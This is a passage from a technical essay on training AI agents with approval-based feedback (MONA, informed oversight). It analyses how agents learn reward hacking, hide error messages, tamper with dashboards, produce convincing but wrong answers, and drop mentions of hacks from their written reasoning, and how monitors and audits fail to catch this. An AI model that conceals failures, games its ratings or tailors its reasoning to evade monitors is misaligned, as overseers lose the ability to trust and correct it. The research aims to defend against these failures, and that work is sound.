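This calculation assumes that each use of a flawed plan has some chance of exposing the flaw. Suppose instead that one flawed plan in ten has a kind of flaw that results never reveal. Training will then teach the model to avoid the other nine and settle on that one. Such plans make up 0.1% of proposals, so a search over 100 finds one 9.5% of the time, and a search over 1,000 finds one 63% of the time. Hindsight then allows ten times as much searching before the same problem appears, but someone has to suffer the −10 for the evaluator to learn from it.

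A manager who rates plans in advance can still mark down later plans that repeat a known flaw. But the agent will then drift towards plans with another flaw that the manager hasn't seen yet. Marklund and colleagues argue that designers can't list every trick in advance, so there may be many such flaws.

### The informed oversight problem

Christiano has written about the second condition under the name of informed oversight. Arbital's *Informed oversight* gives a compact version. An evaluator $B$ rates each action $y$ of an agent $A$, and the agent tries to make the rating $B(y)$ as high as possible. The evaluator cares about the true value $U(y)$. The two aims coincide if $B(y)$ is an efficient estimate of $U(y)$ relative to the agent, which in effect means

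$$\mathbb{E}_A[B(y)] = \mathbb{E}_A[U(y)] \quad \text{for every action } y,$$

where $\mathbb{E}_A$ is the average given everything the agent knows. The evaluator may make plenty of mistakes, provided the agent can't tell beforehand which actions it will overrate.

An evaluator can be smarter than the agent and still approve a bad action. In Christiano's original example, somebody wants to train an AI system to make original art. The system may copy an obscure painting, and an evaluator who knows far more about art might not recognise it. The system has information about the picture's source that the evaluator lacks, and that is enough to earn it an undeserved rating.

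In Christiano's later example, an agent defends a computer against attackers, and a user rates it highly when no attack seems to have happened. The user may have access to everything the agent observes and still not understand what the agent understands about it. He requires the evaluator to learn which facts the agent knows, but not to understand everything the agent does. The payments manager wouldn't need to follow all of the assistant's reasoning, but would need to hear about the refund routine if the assistant had noticed it.

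LessWrong's page on *informed oversight* discusses one attempted solution, which is to show the evaluator the agent's thought processes along with the action. The evaluator could then use all of the agent's information, but would have to understand something about how that particular agent thinks. The page calls for a more general solution.

It may not be enough for the evaluator to know everything the agent knows at the start. In the example with the flawed plans, an agent that can't tell flawed plans from sound ones can't exploit the evaluator. But training still reinforces flawed plans whenever they turn up, and after enough rounds the agent proposes them reliably. The evaluator has to know everything the agent knows throughout training, including whatever the agent learns from the ratings themselves.

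### Hidden error messages

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes training when the evaluator sees only part of what happened. In its main example, an AI assistant installs two pieces of software while the evaluator reads a log. The assistant can add a short command that discards error messages, so a failed installation leaves no trace in the log.

Let $\vec s$ stand for what really happened, $O(\vec s)$ for what the evaluator sees, and $B$ for what the evaluator then believes. If $G$ is the true total reward, the evaluator's feedback reflects

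$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s) = \mathbb{E}_{\vec s\,' \sim B(\cdot \mid O(\vec s))}\big[G(\vec s\,')\big].$$

Training on that feedback maximises how good events look. Write $J(\pi)$ for the average true total under a policy $\pi$ and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ for the average apparent total. Let $\bar E^{+}$ be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates, and $\bar E^{-}$ the average amount by which the evaluator underestimates. Then

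$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \bar E^{+}(\pi) - \bar E^{-}(\pi).$$

Suppose training finds a policy that looks better than the truly best one (higher $J_{\text{obs}}$) but does worse (lower $J$). Lang and colleagues prove that, compared with the best policy, this one must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. They call the first case deceptive inflation. They call the second overjustification, because the agent performs worse in order to make a better impression. The proof doesn't depend on when the evaluator gives the rating, so it applies to foresight as well.

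To see how suspicious the evaluator would have to be, suppose skipping the second installation is worth 0, a failure that shows in the log is worth −5, and a concealed failure is worth −6 because nobody knows to repair it. If the log doesn't mention the second program, the assistant may have skipped the installation, or the installation may have failed and the assistant hid the errors. An evaluator who assigns probability $p$ to a concealed failure values this silent log at $-6p$. A successful installation looks the same with or without the command, so hiding errors gets a higher average rating whenever $-6p > -5$, which holds unless the evaluator is more than 83% sure that a silent log means a concealed failure. In Lang and colleagues' simulations, the assistant switched from hiding errors to normal logging at exactly the level of suspicion their theory predicted.

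In their model, what the evaluator sees depends only on what happened, and the AI system can't add its own account of it. This leaves out the harder problem of written proposals, where the system chooses every word the evaluator reads.

Designers can correct for an evaluator's assumptions about unseen events if they know what those assumptions are. Lang and colleagues built the evaluator's beliefs into the learning process in four small simulations where ordinary training had gone wrong. The corrected version found the best policy in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. It failed in the fourth because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was discarding errors, so no amount of feedback can reveal how much the evaluator would mind errors being discarded. They also prove that if the feedback is enough to identify what the evaluator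 wants, a slightly wrong model of the evaluator's beliefs leads to only slightly wrong conclusions. But for complicated work, nobody has a precise model of what an evaluator believes.

Later game-theoretic work applies the idea to an AI system that can disable its own off switch. If a rational person knows everything the system knows, the system can always leave the decision to that person. When each has only some of the information, the system can have new reasons to disable the switch. The requirement that the person know what the system knows is close to Christiano's condition on the evaluator, though it comes from a different starting point.

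### Convincing answers and unreadable programs

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether ordinary training on approval makes real people worse judges. Most earlier experiments had produced misleading models on purpose, for example by telling them to deceive, but this team used a standard training pipeline and didn't ask for deception.

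In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program for a difficult problem, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge it, during which they could write and run tests. Both models had 7 billion parameters, which was small even then.

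For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of answers and arguments, made without a time limit, and the other on users' preferences from a public chatbot comparison site. For the programs, the researchers first watched the students work and saw that they mostly wrote two or three simple tests. They therefore set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests available and 0 otherwise. This reward agreed with the students' verdicts almost as well as the students agreed with each other.

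| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Questions, unhurried judgments** | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| **Questions, public preferences** | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| **Programs, two simple tests** | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The students put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests.

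The trained programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. The students couldn't follow it, so they relied on their tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one case, a program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3%, but its code was tidy enough for people to spot the mistake.

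These findings fit the four conditions well. People couldn't see the defects in the few minutes they had. Training led the models to outputs that people tended to approve, and there is no sign that such small models had planned to fool anyone. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models got better at the tasks, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. Training on a reliable result therefore removed most of the problem here, as the fourth condition would suggest.

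The study is less informative about careful evaluators. An engineer can spend a day on a change to payment software before approving it, whereas the programming reward was a simple imitation of a hurried student. However, the reward model in the first row of the table was trained on unhurried judgments, and it misled people about as much as the programming reward did. The time limits applied only to the people who checked the results.

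Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at catching a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but did little better than guessing on the programs in their own study. A monitor that catches deliberately trained deception may therefore miss deception that training produces unintentionally.

Since then, the RLHS trial with 200 shoppers has found the same gap between approval and benefit among people who faced the consequences of their choices. Developers also now use far more reinforcement learning to improve models' reasoning, and experiments on current models have found that this substantially increases how often they exploit flaws in their instructions or scoring. More reasoning training leads to a more intensive search, so the third condition is easier to meet than it was in 2024.

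### Penalising what a model admits

In October 2026, Google reported what happened when it accidentally trained on a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a penalty for taking shortcuts that took this text into account. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures from a small run that wasn't part of any production model.

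| | Change over the course of training |
|---|---|
| **Hacking-related terms in the reasoning** | Fell by 61% |
| **Features of solutions that suggest hacking** | Rose by 26% |
| **Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention** | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

In a comparable run where the graders couldn't see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty is therefore probably why the model stopped mentioning them in the penalized run.

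The first row would be misleading by itself. A rough calculation suggests that unmentioned hacks quadrupled while open ones fell by only a tenth, yet anyone who tracked only the model's vocabulary would have thought the penalty was working. Of every 100 hacks at the start, about 11 went unmentioned and 89 were open. If the total rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end, of which 46 went unmentioned and 80 were open. These numbers are approximate because the two measures of hacking may not count exactly the same things.

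Google's run differed from rating a proposal in advance. The model could still earn reward by taking a shortcut, but it was penalized for mentioning one. Under foresight ratings, a shortcut that would fool a later test earns nothing extra unless the evaluator also expects it to do well. The model's reasoning in Google's run also wasn't an argument addressed to an evaluator.

The run suggests that foresight ratings may discourage candour. Suppose the assistant warns in its proposal that the new retry rule may conflict with refunds. If the manager marks the proposal down for the warning, training reinforces versions without it. The assistant could learn to propose better rules, but it is usually easier to learn to propose the same rule and leave the warning out.

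OpenAI studied a similar penalty in the 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring*, which found that adding a monitor of the model's reasoning to the reward can produce better-behaved agents if optimization is light. This agrees with the arithmetic for the flawed plan, whose share also stays small under light optimization.

### Smaller steps and second opinions

Farquhar and colleagues recommend that designers shrink each step until evaluators can judge it accurately. This should help when the size of a change hides a defect. A manager who would miss one bad line in a 2,000-line change may well catch it in a 20-line change. Smaller steps help less when the evaluator lacks a relevant fact. If the assistant submits the retry rule as five small edits, none will mention the refund routine, and the manager will approve all five.

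Critique and debate are meant to supply the missing facts. In critique, a second AI model looks for faults in the proposal, while in debate two models argue opposite sides in front of the evaluator. A critic with the agent's information could tell the manager about the refund routine, and this would directly address the second condition. In the example with the flawed plan, the sound plan would win if a critic exposed the flaw more than one time in nine, just as with results.

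If the critic consistently misses some kinds of flaw, though, training will still favour plans with those flaws. A critic that is rewarded for convincing the evaluator may also learn to raise plausible objections to good plans. Wen and colleagues observed in 2024 that researchers had rarely tested aids such as critics on subtle, misleading errors. Tests on ordinary mistakes can't show how well a critic would catch errors that survived training because they are hard to notice.

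Another idea is to check a few proposals very thoroughly and punish severely. *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes making the penalty inversely proportional to the chance of detection, following a principle of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. Suppose an intensive review catches the flawed plan one time in a hundred. Its average rating drops below the sound plan's 6 if

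$$0.99 \times 8 - 0.01 \times P < 6,$$

which requires a penalty $P$ of more than 192. This would deter an agent that knows its plan is flawed. An agent that has to learn by trial and error would get the penalty so rarely that it might need hundreds of attempts to notice. False alarms are also a problem. If the review wrongly condemned one sound plan in a hundred, no penalty of any size would put the sound plan ahead.

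### Asking the agent to explain itself

An explanation can give the evaluator facts that the proposal leaves out, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that it can also make single-step hacking more likely. Wen and colleagues' study shows why. In its question-answering task, the model had to argue for every answer. Before training, it sometimes invented nonsensical evidence, or started by defending one answer and finished by defending the other. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and their fallacies harder to spot. In one case it backed a wrong answer with invented statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree.

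Christiano suggested rewarding the agent for how informative its explanation is, as well as for the action. Saunders points out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that this has a problem when a good explanation would lower the evaluation. Suppose a fully informative explanation earns 3 extra points. The sound plan then scores 9. The flawed plan scores −7 if the explanation is honest, but if it leaves out the flaw, the plan scores 8 plus whatever the explanation still earns. The sound plan scores higher only if the explanation loses more than 2 of its 3 points for leaving out the flaw. To deduct those points, the designers need a way to notice that something important is missing, but with that, the evaluator could have rated the plan correctly in the first place.

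Evaluators could read the agent's working notes, as LessWrong's page on informed oversight suggests. Current models write out much of their reasoning, so this is more practical than when Christiano described the problem. It works only if the reasoning contains the relevant facts and the agent doesn't tailor it to the evaluator. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research in which monitoring failed when the reasoning was the main clue that something had gone wrong.

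OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two abilities that weaken this kind of oversight: solving problems without written reasoning and controlling what the reasoning shows. Models get better at the first as their basic language training improves and with some design changes, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can strengthen the second. OpenAI regards both as imperfect measures but expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. Developers don't always know how hard a given model is to monitor. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling its written reasoning, which went unnoticed at its release because the test for it didn't exist yet.

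Explanations are most useful when the evaluator can check them. If the assistant says the new rule is safe because the refund routine ignores retried payments, the manager can have someone look at the routine. The manager has no way to check a claim about how customers will feel next month.

### Good actions that look odd

Evaluators also underrate some actions. Suppose the example included a third kind of plan, worth 12 but so strange that it looks like 3. The evaluator would pick a sound plan instead and lose 6 points of value, compared with the 16 lost by picking a flawed plan over a sound one. Searching harder makes the evaluator pick flawed plans more often, but it doesn't make this error more frequent in the same way, because the evaluator never picks the strange plan anyway. The loss can still be very large if the strange plan is exceptionally good, like AlphaGo's Move 37.

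Evaluators can't avoid both errors by becoming more suspicious. In one of Lang and colleagues' simulations, an assistant is supposed to install a program that logs no message when it succeeds. The best policy is to install it quietly. When the evaluator was 90% confident that silence meant success, the assistant learned to skip the installation, since skipping it looked the same in the log. It learned to print a long, detailed log when that confidence was only 10%, though the evaluator would have preferred not to read one.

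In the second case the assistant did the work but wasted effort proving it. Lang and colleagues compare this with a doctoral student who meets a supervisor for an hour each week. Fifteen minutes would be enough to report last week's work, but the student spends the full hour on it, which impresses the supervisor and leaves no time to plan the next week. A payments assistant might learn to attach forty pages of reassuring analysis to a trivial edit, or to propose only changes that are easy to defend.

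Readers of Christiano's work suggested giving a low rating to any action that the evaluator can't understand. This would stop some dangerous proposals, but not the flawed plan in the example, which looks ordinary. It would also reject the strange plan worth 12. This policy makes sense where an unexplained action could do serious harm. If the company applied it to a retry rule that it can switch off in a minute, it would mostly lose good ideas.

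### When results mislead as well

Waiting for results doesn't always correct these errors, because the evaluator may see only some of the results and miss those that would reveal the problem. Lang and colleagues' evaluator reads the log after the installation has finished and still rewards the assistant for hiding the failure. The students in Wen and colleagues' study ran the programs before judging them, but only on a few simple inputs.

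Hiding harm for a month is usually harder than writing a proposal that reads well, but some harm goes unnoticed that long even if no one hides it. If the retry rule charges people twice only when an annual subscription renews, the month's results will look excellent, and a manager who waited for them will be more confident in the rule than one who only read it.

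## Whether outcome information can return without the incentive to tamper

The manager can learn things from a month of payments that no proposal contains, and would like to use them. Whether this is safe depends on how that information enters the assistant's training. If this month's dashboard determines the rating of this month's change, the assistant can raise its rating by tampering with the dashboard. The manager could instead run a simulation, study the results of earlier changes, or use results only to check the ratings.

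### Six ways to construct approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to arrive at a MONA approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety.

| How the evaluator sets the approval | Hacks that could earn approval |
|---|---|
| **1. Predicts whether the step would help if the evaluator finished the task** | One that misleads the evaluator about this step |
| **2. Predicts how useful the step is if the agent carries on, without seeing what it does next** | The same, but the evaluator no longer has to know how to finish the task |
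| **3. Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market** | One that the predictor expects to score well, even if the evaluator wouldn't recognise it |
| **4. Finishes the task, in a simulator or for real, and uses the reward this earns** | One that the evaluator completes without noticing |
| **5. Has the agent finish the task in a simulator** | Any hack that works in the simulator |
| **6. Has the agent finish the task for real, then repeats the calculations of ordinary reinforcement learning** | Any hack |

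The first method is very restrictive, because people can often recognise a good plan they couldn't have carried out themselves. Farquhar and colleagues expect the second to be the right choice in many cases and used it in their main experiments. The sixth is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning.

Safety should decrease down the list because approval depends less and less on anyone seeing why a step is good. The evaluator has to see why with the first two methods, while with a prediction market it is enough that the traders do. From the fourth method on, a step can earn approval just because the run that follows it scores well. Measured reward should increase down the list, since the agent can learn more strategies, including brilliant ones like Move 37.

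This order is based on argument, and Farquhar and colleagues leave testing it in a realistic setting to others. Some of the methods may also differ less than the list suggests. For example, if a market pays traders according to the dashboard, and they forecast the dashboard perfectly, their approvals will on average match those from real runs.

### A frozen model that finishes the task

Farquhar and colleagues tested one form of outcome-based approval in a side experiment. A frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and its score served as the approval for the summary. This is close to the fourth method, except that a model replaces the evaluator. The copy never learned, so the agent couldn't develop a private code with it, and optimization stayed myopic.

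Hacking returned anyway. When the researchers switched the applicants' nationalities, the agent's score changed, as it had under ordinary reinforcement learning.

This doesn't contradict MONA's theorem, which allows the agent an incentive to control its current approval. The roll-out simply made the rest of the task part of that approval:

$$\text{summary} \to \text{frozen copy's decision} \to \text{score} = r^A.$$

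Myopic optimization had removed the credit for later steps, and the roll-out put it back into the first rating.

The experiment covers only one task, and its score rewarded the hack. If the researchers had scored the frozen copy on cash flow alone, hints about nationality would have earned no reward, so the result doesn't show that outcome-based approval always leads to hacking.

### What a simulator must not learn from the agent

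An evaluator can use a simulator to see outcomes without waiting for real ones. For chatbots that give advice, Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt, so that a lie can't distort the simulated outcome. But the evaluator still considers the conversation along with the outcome, so a chatbot might get a higher rating for being charming.

The simulator needs a payment assistant's code to predict what the code would do, but the company can withhold the assistant's explanation and delete the code's comments. It can also prevent the assistant from editing the parts of the simulator that measure success. Otherwise, a change to logging could distort every later simulation.

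A faithful simulation will also reproduce tampering. If a test copy of the payment system includes the dashboard, the line that hides timeouts will hide them there too. The company would have to score the simulation on something else, such as the money that arrives in the simulated accounts. A cruder simulator without a dashboard would give the assistant nothing to tamper with. Farquhar and colleagues likewise note that the agent in their fifth method has no incentive to exploit features that the simulator lacks. But such a simulator is also more likely to miss the double charges.

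### Simulated rewards that don't exist

Even an independent simulator can wrongly predict good results for some actions, and training will then favour those actions. Liang and colleagues' shop left few opportunities for such mistakes, because each customer could only buy one of three items or nothing. An agent that writes code has far more options, so its training is more likely to reinforce actions that exploit a mistake.

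Long simulations can be especially unreliable. In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026) worked with a language model that played text-adventure games much better when it could read records of its earlier attempts. To train a copy to play without the records, they had the model with the records propose decisions at points in the recorded games, and the copy learned to imitate those proposals without anyone carrying them out.

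On average over five games, the copy kept 84% of the improvement when the informed model proposed one decision at each point. It kept 57% when a simulator supplied the game's response and the informed model then made a second decision. In one game, the researchers also simulated up to 100 decisions in a row, and the copy kept 19%. Simulation did help in one of the five games. The experiment tested decisions for a model to copy rather than ratings, but an evaluator who relied on the same simulator would see the same errors.

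A weak test can make a simulator look much better than it is. Madapathi withdrew a claim that a simulator built around cause and effect had reduced safety violations 36-fold. That simulator had learned no links between variables, and the test only checked whether it predicted that setting a variable changes that variable. A payment simulator could pass a similar test by predicting that a retry rule causes retries, without modeling refunds at all.

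In the corrected study, the causal design worked best when the researchers gave the simulator the variables to model. When the simulator had to identify them itself, its excess safety violations in the smaller systems nearly tripled, and it did worse than the simpler designs. A company that simulates its own software at least knows many of the relevant variables, though it may not think to include the old refund routine.

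### Evaluators who learn from earlier results

The manager can also learn from last month's results and still rate this month's change before seeing how it turns out. This is the mildest of the three degrees of blindness, and an evaluator in this position can predict quite well, as the model trained on executed machine-learning programs did.

Heath tried learned evaluators in the grid with the blocked camera. In place of the original experiment's ideal approval, Heath trained two simple classifiers on sample runs. One estimates the chance that an action belongs to intended behaviour, and the other the chance that it belongs to a hack. The approval is the difference:

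$$r^A = P(\text{intended} \mid t,s,a) - P(\text{hack} \mid t,s,a),$$

where $t$ is the time step, $s$ the state and $a$ the action.

With the best learned evaluator, the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes, compared with 99.9% under exact approval.

Too little training may explain both results. Heath's runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 steps, while the original runs lasted about a million. The best run had 1,536 steps, about 0.15% of the original length. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. With more training, this agent might have learned the task or learned to exploit the classifiers' mistakes. Heath also ran most of the settings only once, so chance may have had a large effect.

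The classifiers were trained on data that labelled behaviour as hacked or intended, an advantage that a company might not have. MONA is meant to work even when nobody can recognise a hack. An evaluator that learns from the company's own records would have no labels for hacks that had gone unnoticed.

### When updating the evaluator amounts to outcome training

An evaluator who keeps learning from the agent's results can gradually reintroduce the long-term incentives that myopic optimization removed. In the March-and-April hack, suppose honest work in March earns 2 on the dashboard and altering the dashboard earns 0. In April, a careful change earns 4 whether or not the dashboard has been altered, while a careless one earns 10 if it has and −5 if it hasn't. The evaluator rates each March action by the total the dashboard is likely to show, based on the assistant's past behavior.

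| What the evaluator has seen in April | Rating of honest work in March | Rating of altering the dashboard in March |
|---|---|---|
| **Only careful changes** | 2 + 4 = 6 | 0 + 4 = 4 |
| **Careless changes whenever the dashboard has been altered** | 2 + 4 = 6 | 0 + 10 = 10 |

At first, honest work gets the higher rating in March. But the assistant still occasionally alters the dashboard while exploring, and then it learns that a careless April change earns 10. Once the evaluator has learned from these results, it rates altering the dashboard in March above honest work. The evaluator has carried the credit back from April to March, so the assistant learns a two-step hack even though no action ever got credit for a later reward.

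The general rule, leaving out discounting, is

$$\pi_{k+1}(s) = \arg\max_a \left[\, r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\, v_{\pi_k}(s') \,\right],$$

where $v_{\pi_k}$ is the future reward that the evaluator expects from the agent's current policy. Farquhar and colleagues show that one round of this improves on the policy behind the approval, or at least does no worse. Repeating the round is a standard method called policy iteration. If the forecasts are exact and the agent explores enough, it ends at the same policy that ordinary reinforcement learning is trying to find. Each round carries credit back by one more step, so a ten-step hack takes up to ten rounds.

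Updating the evaluator less often slows this down, but perhaps not by much. In another experiment, Gou and colleagues ran their procedure for five cycles, collecting new attempts from the updated model each time. The average score on six games rose from 7.1 to 47.0, with only 20 attempts per game in total. In a single-cycle comparison, the method reached 43.8, while an ordinary reinforcement learning method reached 29.9 with 57 times as many attempts. Learning from past results can therefore be faster than ordinary outcome training. These scores don't show whether it would also teach tampering faster, but a model that reads about a successful trick in its records could easily propose it again.

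The process depends on the evaluator learning to predict a number that the agent can falsify. If the manager learns from the bank's statements instead, a careless April change counts as −5 whatever the dashboard shows. The assistant then has no reason to make that change, and the manager rates altering the dashboard in March at 4 at most, compared with 6 for honest work. The manager could also refuse to approve a March edit without understanding why it should help. That would stop the hack but also block some good edits.

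### Inferring what another action would have done

Under decoupled approval, the manager often rates a change that nobody installs, so nobody learns its results. Counterfactual world models might supply some of this missing information. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to infer from the record of one action what a different action would have led to in the same circumstances.

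They write each new state as

$$s' = f(s,a,u),$$

where $u$ stands for luck, meaning everything that affects the result apart from the state and the action. From the record of an executed action, the model infers what it can about $u$. It then keeps the luck the same and changes the action. Suppose the company used retry rule A during a month with a public holiday and an outage at one bank. An ordinary simulation of rule B would have to invent a month, including any holidays and outages. A counterfactual model starts from the real month and changes only what B would have done differently.

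Kim and colleagues tested this in a browser game where a dinosaur jumps over cacti and ducks under birds. For example, the model used what happened when the dinosaur stood still to infer what would have happened if it had jumped. Its error in reproducing the obstacles was about a quarter of an ordinary simulator's. Agents trained with it hit 3.8% of obstacles on average, versus 7.9% for those trained with the ordinary simulator. The second group's results varied widely over fifteen runs, so a few very bad runs probably explain much of the difference.

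Their training method uses one real run and three inferred ones, and rates each as good or bad by comparing its total reward with the average of the other three. If the inferences are exact, training on average favors the actions that earn more recorded reward. Otherwise, the resulting bias is at most proportional to the model's average error in predicting that reward.

None of this prevents tampering, because the real run's recorded reward is still part of the comparison. In the earlier example, the useful fix was worth 1, and the tampering edit was worth 0 but added 10 to the recorded rating. Suppose the assistant makes the tampering edit and the recorded rating is 10. An accurate model estimates that the fix would have recorded a 1, so tampering looks better by 9, as in ordinary training. If the model wrongly attributes the extra 10 to luck, it estimates 11 for the fix, which then looks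 better by 1. The method separates an action's effects from luck, and the inflated rating is an effect of the action, so a more accurate model of the dashboard credits tampering more reliably.

A safer use would be to help the manager rate decoupled queries. The assistant would carry out rule A, and the manager would use that month's record to judge rule B. The executed rule could still distort the record. The distortion would cancel out on average if it raised the inferred ratings of all queries equally, by the same proof as for decoupled approval, but not if it made only logging changes look good. The manager would also have to judge the inferred events by the payments themselves, because a logging change would produce an inferred improvement on the dashboard. Kim and colleagues' experiments don't test this use, and the agents in them couldn't alter their own scores.

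The record of rule A also contains only what happened under A. If A never triggers the old refund routine, the month's data give little evidence about whether B would. The method works best when luck affects all actions in about the same way. With four runs, Kim and colleagues can guarantee less noisy training than with independent simulations if the shared effect of luck varies at least 3.8 times as much as its effect on the differences between actions. Double charges that appear only in months with many refunds make those differences vary more.

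### Letting a few real rewards count

In the version of MONA with a longer optimization horizon, an action also earns credit for the next few real rewards, so training can use results that appear within that horizon. With a horizon of a day, the payment assistant would learn from failed tests and crashes. A month would be long enough to include the double charges, if the reward measured them, but also long enough for the line that hides timeouts to increase the assistant's reward.

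The cutoff limits long-term incentives but doesn't remove them. Training at each step counts only the rewards from the next few steps, but those rewards depend on how the agent will act in those steps, and that later behaviour is trained on rewards slightly further ahead. Rewards outside the window can therefore still influence the agent indirectly. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be less harmful than optimizing for those rewards directly, but they say the effects are hard to predict.

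The earlier experiments with noisy approval showed that a somewhat longer horizon can make up for poor foresight without causing hacking. To test how long the horizon could safely be, Farquhar and colleagues built a version of the grid with four semi-transparent boxes, in which the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the further ahead it could look without learning the hack. A company could therefore use a longer horizon if it knew that every serious hack took many steps. It usually won't know this, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend a conservative estimate.

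They also tried removing the approval. The agent then had to look further ahead to do the task, but it was better at avoiding hacking than an agent with very noisy approval. So a company with a very unreliable evaluator can't assume that the evaluator's ratings are better than none.

### Checking the evaluator without rewarding the agent

The company can also use results to audit the evaluator without ever counting them towards the reward for an action. The manager would record a rating for every change before it is installed. Each month, an accountant would pick some installed changes at random and compare their ratings with the bank's statements. If retry rules that touch refunds keep turning out worse than their ratings, the company has learned that the manager overrates that kind of change.

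The held-back programming tests in the MONA experiments and the hindsight ratings from the 200 shoppers already worked roughly this way. The agents had no incentive to influence either check, because its results didn't affect their training.

Random audits become more effective as training amplifies a flaw. In the earlier example, 1% of plans are flawed and results expose the flaw nine times in ten. Each audit therefore has a 0.9% chance of revealing the flaw, and it takes about 330 audits to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case. If training raises the share of flawed plans to 36%, the chance per audit rises to 32%, and eight audits are enough. A small audit programme could therefore miss a rare flaw at the start but catch it once the agent had learned to rely on it. Even a large programme would miss flaws that results never reveal.

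How results influence training depends on what the company does with the audit findings. If the accountant explains the refund problem and the manager starts asking about it, later ratings improve because someone has understood the mistake. If the company instead trains many agents and keeps the one with the best audit, it is selecting agents by outcome, and with enough candidates it may well pick one that happens to fool the auditor.

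The company could also use audits to choose between evaluators. Picking the best of eight managers every quarter passes on at most three bits of information each time, or 12 bits a year, while marking 10,000 edits as good or bad can pass on up to 10,000 bits. The smaller amount makes it much harder for training to find an elaborate hack through the audits, but an audit can still pick the wrong manager. For example, if the accountant used the dashboard, a manager who favoured logging changes would score highly.

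An audit, like any check on real results, finds a problem only after somebody has carried out the action. The company can switch off a bad retry rule and refund the customers, but it would need to rely more on foresight for a change that could permanently lose the payment records.
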